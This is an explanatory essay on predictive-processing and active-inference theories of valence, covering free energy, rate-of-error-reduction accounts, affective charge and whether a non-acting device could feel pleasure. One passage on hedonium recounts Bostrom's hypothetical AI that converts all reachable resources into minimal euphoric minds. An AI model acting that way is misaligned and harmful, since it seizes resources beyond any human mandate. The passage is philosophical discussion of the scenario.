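# Predictive-processing and active-inference theories of valence, and whether pleasure requires action

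## What do valence, prediction error and free energy mean?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind which hold that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and uses the mismatches to correct itself. Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, adds that an organism can also remove a mismatch by acting on the world to make the prediction come true. Since the early 2010s, several researchers have applied these theories to feeling, particularly to why some states feel good and others bad. They disagree about which quantity in the theories corresponds to pleasure, and this disagreement bears on whether something that never acts could feel pleasure.

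### Valence, reward, arousal and desire

Valence is the positive or negative character of a feeling. The relief of a cool drink and the satisfaction of finishing a crossword have positive valence, while toothache and humiliation have negative valence. Joffily and Coricelli (2013) point out in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* that emotion researchers also apply the word to the objects that cause an emotion and to the faces and gestures that express it. Questions about pleasure concern the valence of the feeling itself.

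Reward differs from valence. In psychology and machine learning, a reward is an outcome, or a number representing one, that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely. This can happen without anyone feeling anything. When someone does feel something, the feeling can vary while the outcome stays the same. For example, a meal tastes better to a hungry person than to a full one. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) begins with this old finding by the physiologist Michel Cabanac.

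Arousal is how alert or activated a person is. Rage and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, which is why the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model gives arousal and valence separate axes. Active inference can also separate them. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) describes a formulation by Pattisapu and colleagues in which valence is the gap between the utility an agent expected and the utility it got, while arousal is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, a measure of their uncertainty. Under this formulation, a driver who finds the road clearer than feared would have positive valence, whether or not they are unsure what lies round the next bend.

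Desire is harder to separate from valence, because the two often occur together. In an example from Joffily and Coricelli, Lucia is waiting for a train and wants it to be on time. She feels hope while she is uncertain whether it will be, and happiness once she is certain that it is. Her feeling changes even though her desire stays the same. Some philosophers hold that pleasure reduces to desire, so that a sensation is pleasant if and only if its subject wants to be feeling it. That is a substantive thesis, so the definitions of pleasure and desire should allow it to be false.

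### Generative models, prediction error and precision

A generative model is a system's internal probabilistic model of how its sensory inputs are caused. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) describes its two basic parts. The prior assigns probabilities to the hidden causes before any evidence arrives, and the likelihood gives the probability of each observation given each cause. The causes are called hidden because the system has no direct access to them and must infer them from its inputs.

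A prediction error is the difference between an input and the generative model's prediction. How much an error should change a belief depends on the precision of both the signal and the belief. Precision is estimated reliability, calculated as the inverse of variance. Suppose someone expects bathwater to be 38 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 41, an error of 3 degrees. If the thermometer's variance is 1, its precision is four times that of the expectation, and the best new estimate is 40.4. If its variance is also 4, the same error moves the best estimate only to 39.5.

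### Free energy

Free energy, or F, is a measure of how badly current beliefs and the model account for the inputs. (The name comes from statistical physics; no energy in the everyday sense is involved.) Write s for the hidden causes, o for the observation, p for the generative model and q for the system's current beliefs. Then

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the beliefs are from the true posterior, the beliefs that Bayes' theorem gives after the observation. The second term is surprise, which in this literature means how improbable the observation is under the model, whether or not the observation is startling. Since the divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise.

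In an example with a single cause, someone thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it rained in the night. The street will be wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not. The person then sees that the street is wet. The overall probability of a wet street was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so surprise is −ln 0.76, or 0.27. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior for rain of 0.72 / 0.76, about 0.95. If the person's belief stays at 0.8, its divergence from that posterior is 0.13, and F is 0.41. If the belief moves to 0.95, the divergence disappears and F drops to 0.27. This drop comes entirely from the change in belief, since the street is still wet and the person has taken no action.

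The posterior is easy to compute when there is only one cause, but a real environment contains so many that the sum over all of them is intractable. Free energy, F, is useful here because a system can lower it step by step without computing surprise directly.

The level of F is easily confused with its rate of change. If the street is dry instead of wet, surprise is 1.43, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.24. F is 1.89 while the belief in rain is still at 0.8, and falls to 1.43 once the belief has moved to its proper value of 0.33. The dry street therefore leaves F much higher than the wet street does, but revising the belief lowers F by 0.46, compared with 0.13 for the wet street. The wet street would be more pleasant if pleasure depended on a low level of F, whereas the dry street would be more pleasant if pleasure depended on the fall in F, at least while the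 person is working out what happened. Joffily and Coricelli tie valence to the fall, defining it as the negative of F's rate of change, and they accept that neutral valence may come with either low or high surprise.

### Action as the second way to lower F

Revising beliefs could not have brought F for the dry street below 1.43, since that was the surprise. But if the person wets the street with a garden hose and looks again, with the same model and the same prior, they see the more probable outcome and F can fall to 0.27.

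The algebra shows where the hose comes in. F can also be written as complexity minus accuracy:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

Complexity is how far the beliefs have moved from the prior. Accuracy is how probable the observation is, on average, under those beliefs. On the wet morning, moving the belief to 0.95 adds 0.09 to complexity and cuts inaccuracy from 0.41 to 0.18. Action affects accuracy, because it changes what the system observes, but it doesn't affect complexity. Joffily and Coricelli conclude that organisms act to maximize accuracy, by bringing about the sensations they already predict.

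This account of action seems less strange when applied to a body than to a street. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a surprising state in the technical sense. A fish that fails to avoid such states will not survive long. They explain bodily movement in a similar way, with the motor system predicting how the limbs will feel once they have moved and reflexes then making those predictions true. Autonomic reflexes may do the same for predictions about temperature and other internal conditions.

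Reflexes deal with the present mismatch, but a system needs policies to choose among futures. Policies are possible sequences of action that the system can evaluate and select. Its generative model also needs an action model, which predicts what each policy would bring about. A policy's score is its expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) split G into risk and ambiguity in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes a policy would probably produce and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would remain even if the hidden causes were known.

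Suppose a gardener wants the street wet to keep the dust down, and that this preference amounts to a distribution of 0.9 for wet and 0.1 for dry. Waiting for rain, on the figures above, gives a wet street with probability 0.76. The risk is 0.08 and the ambiguity 0.36, so G is 0.44. Suppose hosing gives a wet street with probability 0.98 whether or not it rained. The risk is then 0.05 and the ambiguity 0.10, so G is 0.15. Hosing has the lower G, so the gardener should hose. Recent modelling work such as *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* uses an equivalent calculation, in which G is the negative of expected utility, minus information gain. Waiting has an expected utility of −0.63 and an information gain of 0.19, because the state of the street would be evidence about the rain. Hosing has an expected utility of −0.15 and no information gain, because the street is equally likely to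 be wet whether or not it rained. An action's G is therefore lower the better its expected outcomes match the gardener's preferences and the more information it provides, though here the information from waiting is not enough to change the choice.

Active inference encodes preferences as probabilities in the generative model, and Joffily and Coricelli say explicitly that expected states take the place of desired ones. But people can expect things they don't want, as when a patient before surgery confidently forecasts a painful night. So the priors that encode preferences cannot just be the system's best forecasts, and any theory that derives valence from F or G has to specify which kind of prior it uses.

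Another difference is that G is defined only for a system that has policies to score, whereas F could fall for the person at the window without any policies. This matters for theories like Hesp and colleagues', in which valence follows confidence in one's action model.

### Hedonium and the non-acting generator

Ethical hedonism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, is the claim that only pleasure has worth and only pain or displeasure has negative worth. Anyone who accepts it and thinks pleasure could be manufactured has a reason to want it manufactured efficiently. Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" for the product in a 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "matter organized in a configuration that is optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience". Bostrom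 imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which converts the resources it can reach into minimal minds in states of euphoria. To save computation, it leaves out every faculty that is not essential to pleasure, so it might simulate the reward circuitry but not memory, sensory perception, executive function or language.

Bostrom's passage doesn't specify what is "essential" to pleasure, and a theory of valence should. If pleasure depends on choosing between policies, then executive function is essential, and a device without it would produce no pleasure.

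Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, raises a more basic objection. Shulman compares units of pleasure per joule with units of pain per joule, but Knutsson objects that nobody has explained what such a unit is, so the comparison is like asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Knutsson argues that using the just noticeable difference as the unit does not help much, because building a machine to produce as many such differences as possible might seem like cheating. The theories of valence built on F and G do offer definite quantities, but the same worry applies to them, since a machine could in principle score well on a formula without having anything we would recognise as pleasure.

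A non-acting generator is a hypothetical device meant to have pleasure while producing no behaviour and controlling nothing outside itself. It is a purer case than Bostrom's. Whether it could have pleasure is unclear, partly because "pleasure requires action" can mean at least three things.

The claim that pleasure requires action can mean that the system must be acting at the time. This is hard to believe of people. Balduzzi cites patients who are aware during surgery while a drug blocks their muscles. They cannot move, but they can suffer acutely.

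Or it can mean that the system must be able to act. Balduzzi's own theory restricts valence to self-sustaining systems, those that run down unless they do something about it, and counts an animal as self-sustaining while it is asleep, idle or restrained. (Balduzzi's notion of an action is broad enough to include the firing of a neuron, so even the paralysed patient is acting in that sense.)

It can also mean that the system must model its own actions as well as perform them. A sleepwalker who hosed the street overnight and doesn't remember it will take the wet street as evidence of rain, because the model they use to interpret the street doesn't include their own action. Friston and colleagues make the distinction formally. They call a system "inert" if it has no states through which its inside can influence its surroundings, and show that its internal dynamics can still take the form of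 a Bayesian filter, a procedure for tracking hidden causes from incoming data. Other systems act like a thermostat, cancelling errors as they arise. What they call "strange" systems have to infer their own actions from the sensory consequences, so their beliefs about what they are doing are distinct from the actions themselves.

Strange systems are by definition a subclass of systems that act, so this typology has no category for a device that models actions it cannot perform. Yet a non-acting generator might be such a device, with a rich model of policies and no outputs. Friston and colleagues add that no one can observe whether an inert system minimises free energy, because its internal states have no visible effect outside it. The builder of a generator would be somewhat better placed, knowing its design, but could never check that design against anything the device did.

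## Is pleasure the rate at which prediction error falls?

In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that feelings depend on how fast people are approaching their goals, rather than on how close they are. In their model, one feedback loop guides action to reduce the gap between the present situation and the goal. A second loop measures how fast the gap is closing and compares that speed with a standard. People feel good when their progress is faster than the standard and bad when it is slower, so a medical student who learns something every week can still feel bad if the course requires a quicker pace.

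A later chapter on the model, *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, lists two predictions that distinguish the model from other theories. First, pursuing something attractive and avoiding something unpleasant can each feel good or bad, depending on how well it is going. Second, people who feel good will coast, or put in less effort. Coasting makes sense if feelings are part of a feedback loop, because such a loop corrects deviations from its standard in both directions.

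Carver and Scheier were describing the progress of a person who is acting. The predictive-processing versions of their idea replace distance from a goal with prediction error or free energy. Free energy can fall through a change of belief alone, so in these versions a person could, at least in theory, feel good without doing anything.

### Valence as the fall in free energy

Joffily and Coricelli apply their definition of valence separately to each level of a hierarchical generative model. Low levels of such a model predict raw sensory data, and higher levels predict slower and more abstract features of the world. If Fᵢ is the free energy at level i, then

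valence at level i = −dFᵢ/dt

The same sensation can therefore be pleasant at one level, where F is falling, and unpleasant at another, where it is rising.

Joffily and Coricelli need the separate levels to explain pleasant surprises, because on their definition violated expectations are always unpleasant and fulfilled ones always pleasant. If an old friend who moved to a distant city years ago suddenly appears at the door, they say, the visit violates expectations about where the friend physically is, which is unpleasant at that level, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people one loves. They treat foreseen harms the same way. A pedestrian who sees a bicycle coming straight at them has their expectations about moving bodies confirmed, while their expectation of walking down the street unhurt is increasingly violated.

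Some evidence suggests that surprise has an unpleasant component even when the news is good. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, cites studies in which people and monkeys at first reacted negatively, if only briefly, to surprises that included better-than-expected offers. Still, dividing valence between levels makes the theory hard to refute, because for almost any feeling one can posit a level at which F is moving in the right direction. Joffily and Coricelli accept that their hypotheses are testable only once someone specifies a generative model. They also guess that felt valence mostly follows the higher levels and felt surprise the lower ones. An experimenter would have to decide which levels count before collecting the data.

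Joffily and Coricelli then use the second derivative of F, the rate at which its rate of change changes, to tell emotions apart.

| Emotion | What F is doing | dF/dt | d²F/dt² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Falling faster and faster | Negative | Negative |
| Happiness | Falling more and more slowly | Negative | Positive |
| Fear | Rising faster and faster | Positive | Positive |
| Unhappiness | Rising more and more slowly | Positive | Negative |
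| Relief | Turning from rising to falling | Positive to negative | |
| Disappointment | Turning from falling to rising | Negative to positive | |
| Neutral | Staying constant | Zero | Zero |

The idea is that an accelerating fall in F suggests F will drop further, whereas a slowing fall has mostly happened already. This is meant to match a distinction philosophers draw between "epistemic" emotions such as hope and fear, which involve uncertainty, and "factive" ones such as happiness and unhappiness, which involve firm belief.

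The scheme seems to have relief the wrong way round. If F changes smoothly, it must rise more and more slowly just before it turns downward and fall faster and faster just afterwards, so relief always comes between unhappiness and hope. Unhappiness is supposed to be the certain state and hope the uncertain one. But Joffily and Coricelli start from the view that relief marks a passage from uncertainty to certainty, as when Lucia, who feared that her train was late, learns that it isn't. Disappointment, which always comes between happiness and fear, has the same problem. Joffily and Coricelli also say that it is unclear what the second derivative corresponds to in psychology. The definition of valence needs only the first derivative, so one could keep it without the table.

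### A learner that only watches

In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence sets the learning rate, the weight a learner gives to new evidence compared with old. If F is rising, the world has probably changed, so old evidence is a poorer guide to it. Negative valence therefore increases the variance of the learner's belief exponentially, so that the next observation changes the belief more. Positive valence reduces the variance. A separate constant, which they interpret as mood, makes the learner more or less confident regardless of what it observes.

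They tested this on a simulated slot machine that pays either $1 or nothing. Two learners received the same 320 outcomes. For the first 100, the probability of a payout was 0.5. It then switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 outcomes, and the last 100 outcomes repeated the first 100 in the same order. One learner, from earlier work by Mathys and colleagues, explicitly estimated the machine's volatility, using three hidden states and three parameters. The other used valence instead of a volatility estimate, with two hidden states and two parameters, one for mood and one for its sensitivity to valence.

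With mood and sensitivity both at zero, the valence learner settled on a probability of 0.5 and missed the changes. With a mood of −0.13, it followed them much as the volatility learner did. Adding a sensitivity of 0.8 made its estimates move faster and come closer to the true probability. It also returned to a fairly stable baseline in the last stage, where the volatility learner was less steady than it had been when the same outcomes first occurred. Good tracking required a somewhat negative mood, but a very low one would leave the learner unable to tell a volatile period from a calm one.

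In a further 100 runs, Joffily and Coricelli measured how uncertain the learner was just after each emotion in the table. In the calm stages, its average variance was 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. In the volatile stage, the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. They take this as support for the table, because the traditional link between uncertainty and hope or fear appeared even though they had defined the emotions without mentioning uncertainty. But part of the gap may come from how they built the learner. Hope and fear occur when F is changing faster and faster, so they tend to come with large changes in F. Because valence affects variance exponentially, a large rise in F adds more variance than an equally large fall removes, which would push up the average for hope and fear.

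The learner takes no actions. It doesn't decide whether to play, and its beliefs don't affect the next outcome. *How mood tunes prediction* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2020) describes it as learning to maximize reward, but it has no choices through which it could do that. It also doesn't prefer winning. The dollar is only a label for one of two outcomes, and a long run of losses lowers F in the same way as a long run of wins. If the definition is right, a gambler whose only expectations were about the machine would enjoy a predictable losing streak.

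Joffily and Coricelli say that a learner need not represent its own valence, though they allow that humans may do so explicitly. Valence arises as the learner estimates hidden states. They assign positive and negative valence even to the learner with zero sensitivity, a learner that valence does not affect. Their definition thus requires neither action nor an action model, which Hesp and colleagues regard as a defect.

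Adding preferences is another way to make wins differ from losses. Pattisapu and colleagues do this in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024), which measures valence as actual minus expected utility. The utility of an observation is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. Suppose a gambler's preferences assign 0.9 to a win and 0.1 to a loss, and the machine pays half the time. Expected utility is then −1.20, so a win has a valence of +1.10 and a loss −1.10. A win and a loss would leave F at the same value for Joffily and Coricelli's learner if it gave each outcome a probability of 0.5. Pattisapu and colleagues also object that computing emotions only from F and its derivatives conflates valence with arousal.

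### Over what interval should F fall?

When a system receives an input and revises its beliefs correctly, F can only fall or stay the same, because the revision consists of lowering F. If valence depended only on how F changed during this process, it could never be negative, however dreadful the input.

F can rise or fall from one input to the next. Suppose the person from the earlier example starts two consecutive mornings with the same 0.8 belief in overnight rain, then sees a wet street on the first and a dry one on the second. F settles at 0.27 on the first morning and 1.43 on the second, and this rise of 1.16 makes the dry street unpleasant. But during the second morning F falls by 0.46 as the person revises the belief, which makes the thinking pleasant.

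Joffily and Coricelli define valence as a continuous rate, but in their simulation they compare F between successive trials, after the learner has updated its beliefs. This allows losses of predictability to register as negative. Some of their own examples need a shorter interval. They suggest that people enjoy a magic trick or a joke most when surprise gives way to understanding. But a patient who puzzles over a test result and then realises that it means cancer has also made sense of a confusing input, and few patients would call that moment pleasant. A defender of the theory can appeal to the patient's violated expectation of good health at a higher level, but then how F changes while the patient puzzles over the result explains very little of what the patient feels.

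*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* proposes dividing Pattisapu and colleagues' measure of valence by the length of the model's time step, so that a simulated driver's emotions do not depend on how finely the simulation divides time. This puts the numbers into the same units, but it doesn't settle how long an interval a feeling should summarise. Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, argue that no fixed interval is right, because an activity needs more careful monitoring when errors are large than when it is going well.

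The choice of interval affects what a system without actions could feel. If the short interval is right, any device that revises its beliefs would feel some pleasure with each new input. If the longer interval is right, a system without actions would need inputs that became easier to predict, and something else would have to supply them because the system cannot choose its inputs.

### Progress faster than expected

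A person walking down the street constantly reduces small errors in balance and vision, and usually feels very little about it. Van de Cruys takes this as a reason to bring back the part of Carver and Scheier's model that the simple definition leaves out, the standard of comparison. If r is the actual rate of error reduction, −dF/dt, and r̂ is the rate the system expected, then

valence = r − r̂

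Suppose two people are solving the same crossword and each reduces error by 0.2 units a minute. If one expected a rate of 0.1 and the other 0.3, their valences are +0.1 and −0.1 under the revised definition, whereas both would be +0.2 under the simple one. Under the revised definition, someone can also feel better than neutral while error is rising, as long as it is rising more slowly than expected.

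This explains several things that the simple rate does not. Walking feels neutral because the walker expects to walk successfully. A pleasure fades as the system learns to expect the progress that produced it. People who expect very fast progress will tend to be dissatisfied even if they do well, and Van de Cruys suggests that this may partly explain differences in temperament. A joke first presents something incongruous, so the listener expects little progress in making sense of it. The punchline then resolves the incongruity all at once, and the listener laughs because progress is much faster than expected.

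The revision also helps with the dark-room problem, the objection that a creature that aimed only to minimise prediction error would find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual answer is that real animals expect to eat and move about, so a dark room soon becomes surprising. Van de Cruys adds that an animal that expects errors to keep falling will not be satisfied by any unchanging situation, because there is nothing left in it to learn.

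Van de Cruys's evidence mostly supports a role for changes in error, but doesn't show that they must be measured against an expected rate. In a study by Schouppe and colleagues, people did a Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that could spell out a different colour. Mismatched words were unpleasant, but after responding to them successfully, people showed more positive affect than after matching words. We would expect this if resolving a large error feels better than having a small error throughout. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that monkeys would work for a cue that revealed early what reward was coming, even though the cue made no difference to the reward. The monkeys evidently wanted the information, but it is harder to say whether they enjoyed getting it, since the experiment measured their choices.

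Van de Cruys still gives the simple rate some role. In his account, unexpected changes in progress produce the short, intense episodes that people ordinarily call emotions, while steady progress may produce a diffuse sense of well-being. The theory is then compatible with both a contented walker and an indifferent one, unless it also specifies how the rate and unexpected changes in it combine.

A system that uses the expected rate needs to predict its own success at predicting. Van de Cruys suggests that the brain could learn to do this with mechanisms it already has, because expected precision is in effect a prediction of how large errors will be. It is still unclear whether those mechanisms can track expected rates of change, and Van de Cruys wrote in 2017 that there was no direct neural evidence of such computations. Balduzzi's more basic objection is that rate theories have no fixed reference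 point apart from a goal or set point that the modeller chooses. A learned expectation is less arbitrary than the modeller's choice, but it can still be badly wrong. If valence is r − r̂, a system that always underestimated its own progress would have higher valence than one that made the same progress and predicted it accurately.

### Mood as expected progress

Kiverstein and colleagues extend the theory to mood, which they define as "momentum", the rate at which a person expects F to fall over a longer period. Someone who finds berries on several bushes in a row may conclude that spring has arrived and become more hopeful about other bushes. A good mood turns local success into a general expectation, which is efficient when good outcomes tend to occur together. When the berries run out, disappointment lowers both mood and expectation, and the person begins to look elsewhere.

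They illustrate this with a student who expects As and starts getting Cs at university. Each C is worse than expected, so the student feels bad and comes to expect less. Small improvements then exceed the new expectation and lift the student's mood, provided the student has also found better ways to study. The same adjustment would explain why lottery winners in research they cite were elated only briefly before returning to roughly their earlier level of well-being.

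On their account, this adjustment fails in major depression. The person learns too slowly from setbacks, so they keep expecting unrealistically rapid progress and keep being disappointed. A reviewer objected that depressed people have too little confidence, not too much. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the low confidence develops later. For example, a child who expects loving parents but is abused is repeatedly disappointed, cannot change the situation by acting, and eventually expects only failure. This answers the objection but makes it less clear what mood is. If a good mood is an expectation of rapid progress, a person who still has that expectation should be in a good mood, at least until they lose it.

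The role of expectation is the least settled part of the theory. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, propose that the valence of a feeling about one's own mental processes is the expected rate of error reduction, which the brain predicts from changes in the body. One such feeling is the feeling of knowing that leads quiz contestants to press the buzzer before they have the answer. For Van de Cruys, a higher expected rate makes a given amount of progress feel worse, but for Fernández Velasco and Loev, the higher expected rate itself feels good. Both could be right about different moments, since the contestant may enjoy expecting to know the answer and then feel worse because of that expectation if no answer comes. But a theory that combined them would have to explain when an expectation is itself pleasant and when it is the standard against which progress is judged.

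Kiverstein and colleagues connect these ideas to action much more closely than Joffily and Coricelli do. They present mood as a consequence of acting to minimise expected free energy, and suggest that an agent uses the rate at which F changes to judge how much to trust the actions open to it. But r − r̂ doesn't require action. The slot-machine learner could keep a running estimate of how fast its errors usually fall and compare each trial with it, without choosing anything. The expected-rate version adds to the simple one a model of the system's own learning, which need not include a model of its actions.

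### Would any learning program be pleased?

Prediction error falls as a program fits a line to data step by step, and as a spam filter trains. If pleasure is falling prediction error, these programs seem to feel pleasure, and to feel it most near the start of training, when error usually falls fastest. Joffily and Coricelli's own learner is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, but by their definition it went through hope, fear and relief over a few hundred outcomes resembling coin tosses. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the definition.

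Van de Cruys writes that valence is "not something added to these error dynamics, it is those dynamics". If he means this as an identity, then anything with the right error dynamics has valence, and he can't avoid the conclusion that the spreadsheet has some pleasure by adding a further requirement. A defender could accept that the spreadsheet has a tiny amount of pleasure, but it isn't clear why the amount should be tiny. Free energy adds up over independent inputs, so a program that predicts a million of them can reduce F far more than one that predicts a single slot machine, though it is no more plausible that the larger program feels anything.

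A more modest position is that the formula gives the valence of a feeling if there is one, and that we need a theory of consciousness to determine which systems have feelings. This fits Joffily and Coricelli's proposal to test their theory by comparing changes in F with people's verbal reports. It also fits Fernández Velasco and Loev, who treat valence as a felt quality of conscious experiences. On this view, the spreadsheet isn't a counterexample. But the rate theory would no longer settle whether pleasure requires action, because consciousness might require action even if valence doesn't.

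One could also require a system to monitor its rate of progress and use the result. Van de Cruys describes comparing errors over time as a second-order process, a kind of metacognition. A line-fitting program with a fixed learning rate makes no such comparison. Kiverstein and colleagues say that a system has an "inner life" if it adjusts how it engages with its surroundings according to how well it is doing.

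This requirement excludes few programs beyond the simplest. Schillaci and colleagues simulated a robot that could move its camera in two directions. One neural network chose motor commands to reach visual goals, and another predicted what the camera would see as a result. The system recorded its prediction errors for each goal and used their trends to choose what to practise next. It also fitted a line to its overall error and used the slope to decide how much random movement to add. In their experiments, it outperformed approaches with fixed goals and fixed amounts of exploration. The robot monitors its own progress and acts on what it finds, so it seems to meet the requirement. However, Schillaci and colleagues were trying to improve its learning and did not test whether it felt anything. More ordinary software also comes close. Joffily and Coricelli compare their rule to Levenberg–Marquardt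 regularization, a standard optimisation method that takes more cautious steps when the quantity it is minimising fails to change as expected.

Most of these programs have nothing at stake when they predict. Van de Cruys argues that predictions matter to an organism because its survival depends on staying within certain bodily limits, such as a range of temperatures. An organism may die if it predicts badly, whereas a spam filter only lets through more spam. Balduzzi makes a similar point about language models. He thinks their training is not felt because the loss, the error score that training reduces, is imposed from outside, and the updates aren't driven by anything that keeps the model going.

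Requiring something to be at stake is the most convincing way to exclude the spreadsheet, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Van de Cruys's account, which describes valence as detached from any particular utility and says that emotions can arise from any kind of processing, including the appreciation of abstract art. Perhaps the requirement applies to the whole system rather than to each error, so that once a system has something at stake, all its errors count, including errors about paintings. In that case, the pleasure of solving a crossword depends on the solver being alive, even though the crossword has no bearing on survival.

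If so, action returns to the theory along with the body. Van de Cruys points out that an animal can shiver when it is cold but cannot restore its glucose without dealing with its surroundings, and that this is why it needs perception and action. But on his account shivering is already a kind of action, since it changes the body to match a prediction, as moving a limb does. A patient who gets glucose from a drip still has a body that keeps itself warm. So to exclude the spreadsheet, the theory may only have to require that a system regulate itself, which a device could do without controlling anything outside itself.

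## Is valence a measure of confidence in one's own plans?

In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Hesp and colleagues suggest that a creature infers how well it is doing from how much it can trust its own action model. They call this estimate "subjective fitness" and think of valence as a belief about it. Because this theory derives valence from plans, it implies that the learner at the slot machine, which has no plans, has no valence either.

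### From perception to valence in five steps

Hesp and colleagues build up their theory through five models, each of which adds something to the one before. Applied to the gardener and the street, they look like this:

| Step | What the model adds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A prior and a likelihood | Inferring from a wet street that it rained |
| Anticipation | Beliefs about how hidden causes change | Expecting the street to be dry by noon |
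| Action | Policies, each with its own G | Preferring the hose to waiting for rain |
| Confidence | An adjustable precision for G | Learning how far to trust that preference |
| Valence | A hidden state that predicts this precision | Inferring whether things are going well or badly |

The precision at the confidence step, written γ, controls how much differences in G affect the choice of policy. Before there is any evidence about how the policies are working out, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−γG). Hosing had a G of 0.15 and waiting a G of 0.44. The gardener gives hosing a probability of 0.57 if γ is 1 and 0.95 if γ is 10. Hosing is the better plan in both cases, but a gardener with low precision is only slightly more likely to hose than to wait.

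A system at the confidence step estimates γ from experience. Affective charge, or AC, is the update to that estimate:

AC = (π₀ − π) · G

Here π₀ stands for the prior beliefs about policies and π for the posterior ones. The dot means multiplying each policy's loss of probability by its G and adding the results. AC is therefore the average G under the old beliefs minus the average under the new ones. The formula appears with both signs in the 2021 paper, but with the order used here, a positive AC always means that confidence is rising.

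Affective charge first appears at the confidence step. A system at the action step already has policy beliefs and values of G, so an observer could calculate the product that defines affective charge. But the system's precision is fixed, so the product would not update anything. A system that stops at perception or anticipation has no values of G, even if it predicts the street well.

### A choice between two plans

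Suppose an animal has two policies, with G = (1, 3), and its precision γ is 1. Its prior beliefs are then (0.88, 0.12), which strongly favour the better policy. When the animal receives observations, each policy gets a value F, which measures how badly the observations fit the assumption that the animal is following that policy. The posterior probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−γG − F).

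If the observations support the better plan, with F = (0, 1), its probability rises to 0.95. The average G falls from 1.24 to 1.09, so AC is about +0.14. If they count against it, with F = (1, 0), its probability drops to 0.73. The average G rises to 1.54, and AC is about −0.30. In this scheme precision is 1/β, and each update subtracts AC from β. If β starts at 1, one update raises precision to 1.17 in the first case and lowers it to 0.77 in the second.

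Hesp and colleagues emphasise that charge adds a sign to an otherwise unsigned quantity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policy beliefs is positive in both the good case (0.03) and the bad case (0.08). Multiplying by G distinguishes a move towards better plans from a move towards worse ones.

The same amount of evidence produces a larger negative than positive charge here because the animal was already confident. The probability of the better plan could rise by at most 0.12, which limits AC to +0.24, but it could fall by as much as 0.88, for an AC of −1.76.

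Affective charge (AC) also differs from the fall in free energy that Joffily and Coricelli use. If something startling raises F by 5 for both plans, the policy beliefs don't change and AC is zero, although the rise would be unpleasant on Joffily and Coricelli's definition. Later writers sometimes blur this distinction. *Born to act*, a paper on desire and deferred action, describes affective charge as scoring how prediction errors change over time, before connecting it with confidence in policies. Changes in prediction error affect that confidence only when the errors favour one plan over another.

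### The fleeing animal

One objection is that an animal running from a predator seems to have no doubt about what to do, yet is presumably terrified. If valence follows confidence, the animal should feel fine.

Certainty about which plan to follow differs from confidence in the action model. Suppose an animal's better plan is to graze, with a G of 1, and its other plan is to flee, with a G of 3. A predator appears, and the observations now fit grazing very badly, so F is 6 for grazing and 0 for fleeing. The probability of fleeing rises from 0.12 to 0.98. The animal is now almost certain of its plan, but AC is −1.73 because its belief has moved from a plan with low G to one with high G. The sign of AC depends on the direction in which the beliefs moved, and a large move toward higher G can still produce a confident posterior.

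This answer depends on the predator changing only F, as it did in the example, but seeing a predator should also make grazing a much worse plan. If the animal first recalculates G as (8, 3), its prior beliefs already favour fleeing by 0.99 to 0.01. Further evidence for fleeing, with F = (1, 0), then gives an AC of about +0.02, so the animal is very slightly encouraged by how its escape is going. Perhaps that is true of a successful escape after the first shock, but the theory can't predict the sign of AC until it specifies the order of the calculation.

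Situations that are bad whatever one does pose a further problem, because the formula measures how beliefs shift among the available plans and not how good the best plan is. Adding 10 to every G leaves AC unchanged, since the probabilities sum to 1 both before and after the update. A prisoner whose options all become worse by the same amount overnight therefore has the same AC as before.

Balduzzi avoids this problem by measuring from a fixed point. He defines valence, without using a generative model, as the rate at which a system's overall responsiveness grows or shrinks, counting only changes caused by its internal signals. The scale is logarithmic and its lower end is roughly death, so the same absolute loss counts for more when the system is closer to dying. But this is also a rate theory, so a prisoner who stays close to death without getting any closer would have a valence near zero.

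### Charge as evidence for valence

In the last of the five models, valence is a hidden cause that the system has to infer, as the person at the window inferred rain. The model's upper level contains a state that is either positive or negative, and each value predicts a different degree of precision. Affective charge is evidence about which value currently holds, rather than the valence itself.

Inferred valence can be positive even when the current charge is negative. Suppose an agent gives positive valence a probability of 0.9, then has a setback whose negative charge is three times as likely if its valence is negative as if it is positive. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of positive valence falls to 0.75, so the agent still infers that things are going well. A second such setback lowers the probability to 0.5, and a third to 0.25. (This calculation leaves out the agent's beliefs about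 how valence changes by itself over time.) Inferred valence therefore behaves more like a mood than charge does, because a single disappointment may not reverse it.

An agent that infers positive valence starts the next occasion with higher precision, so it commits to its plans before it has any new evidence for them. Hesp and colleagues treat adjusting one's own confidence in this way as a kind of mental action.

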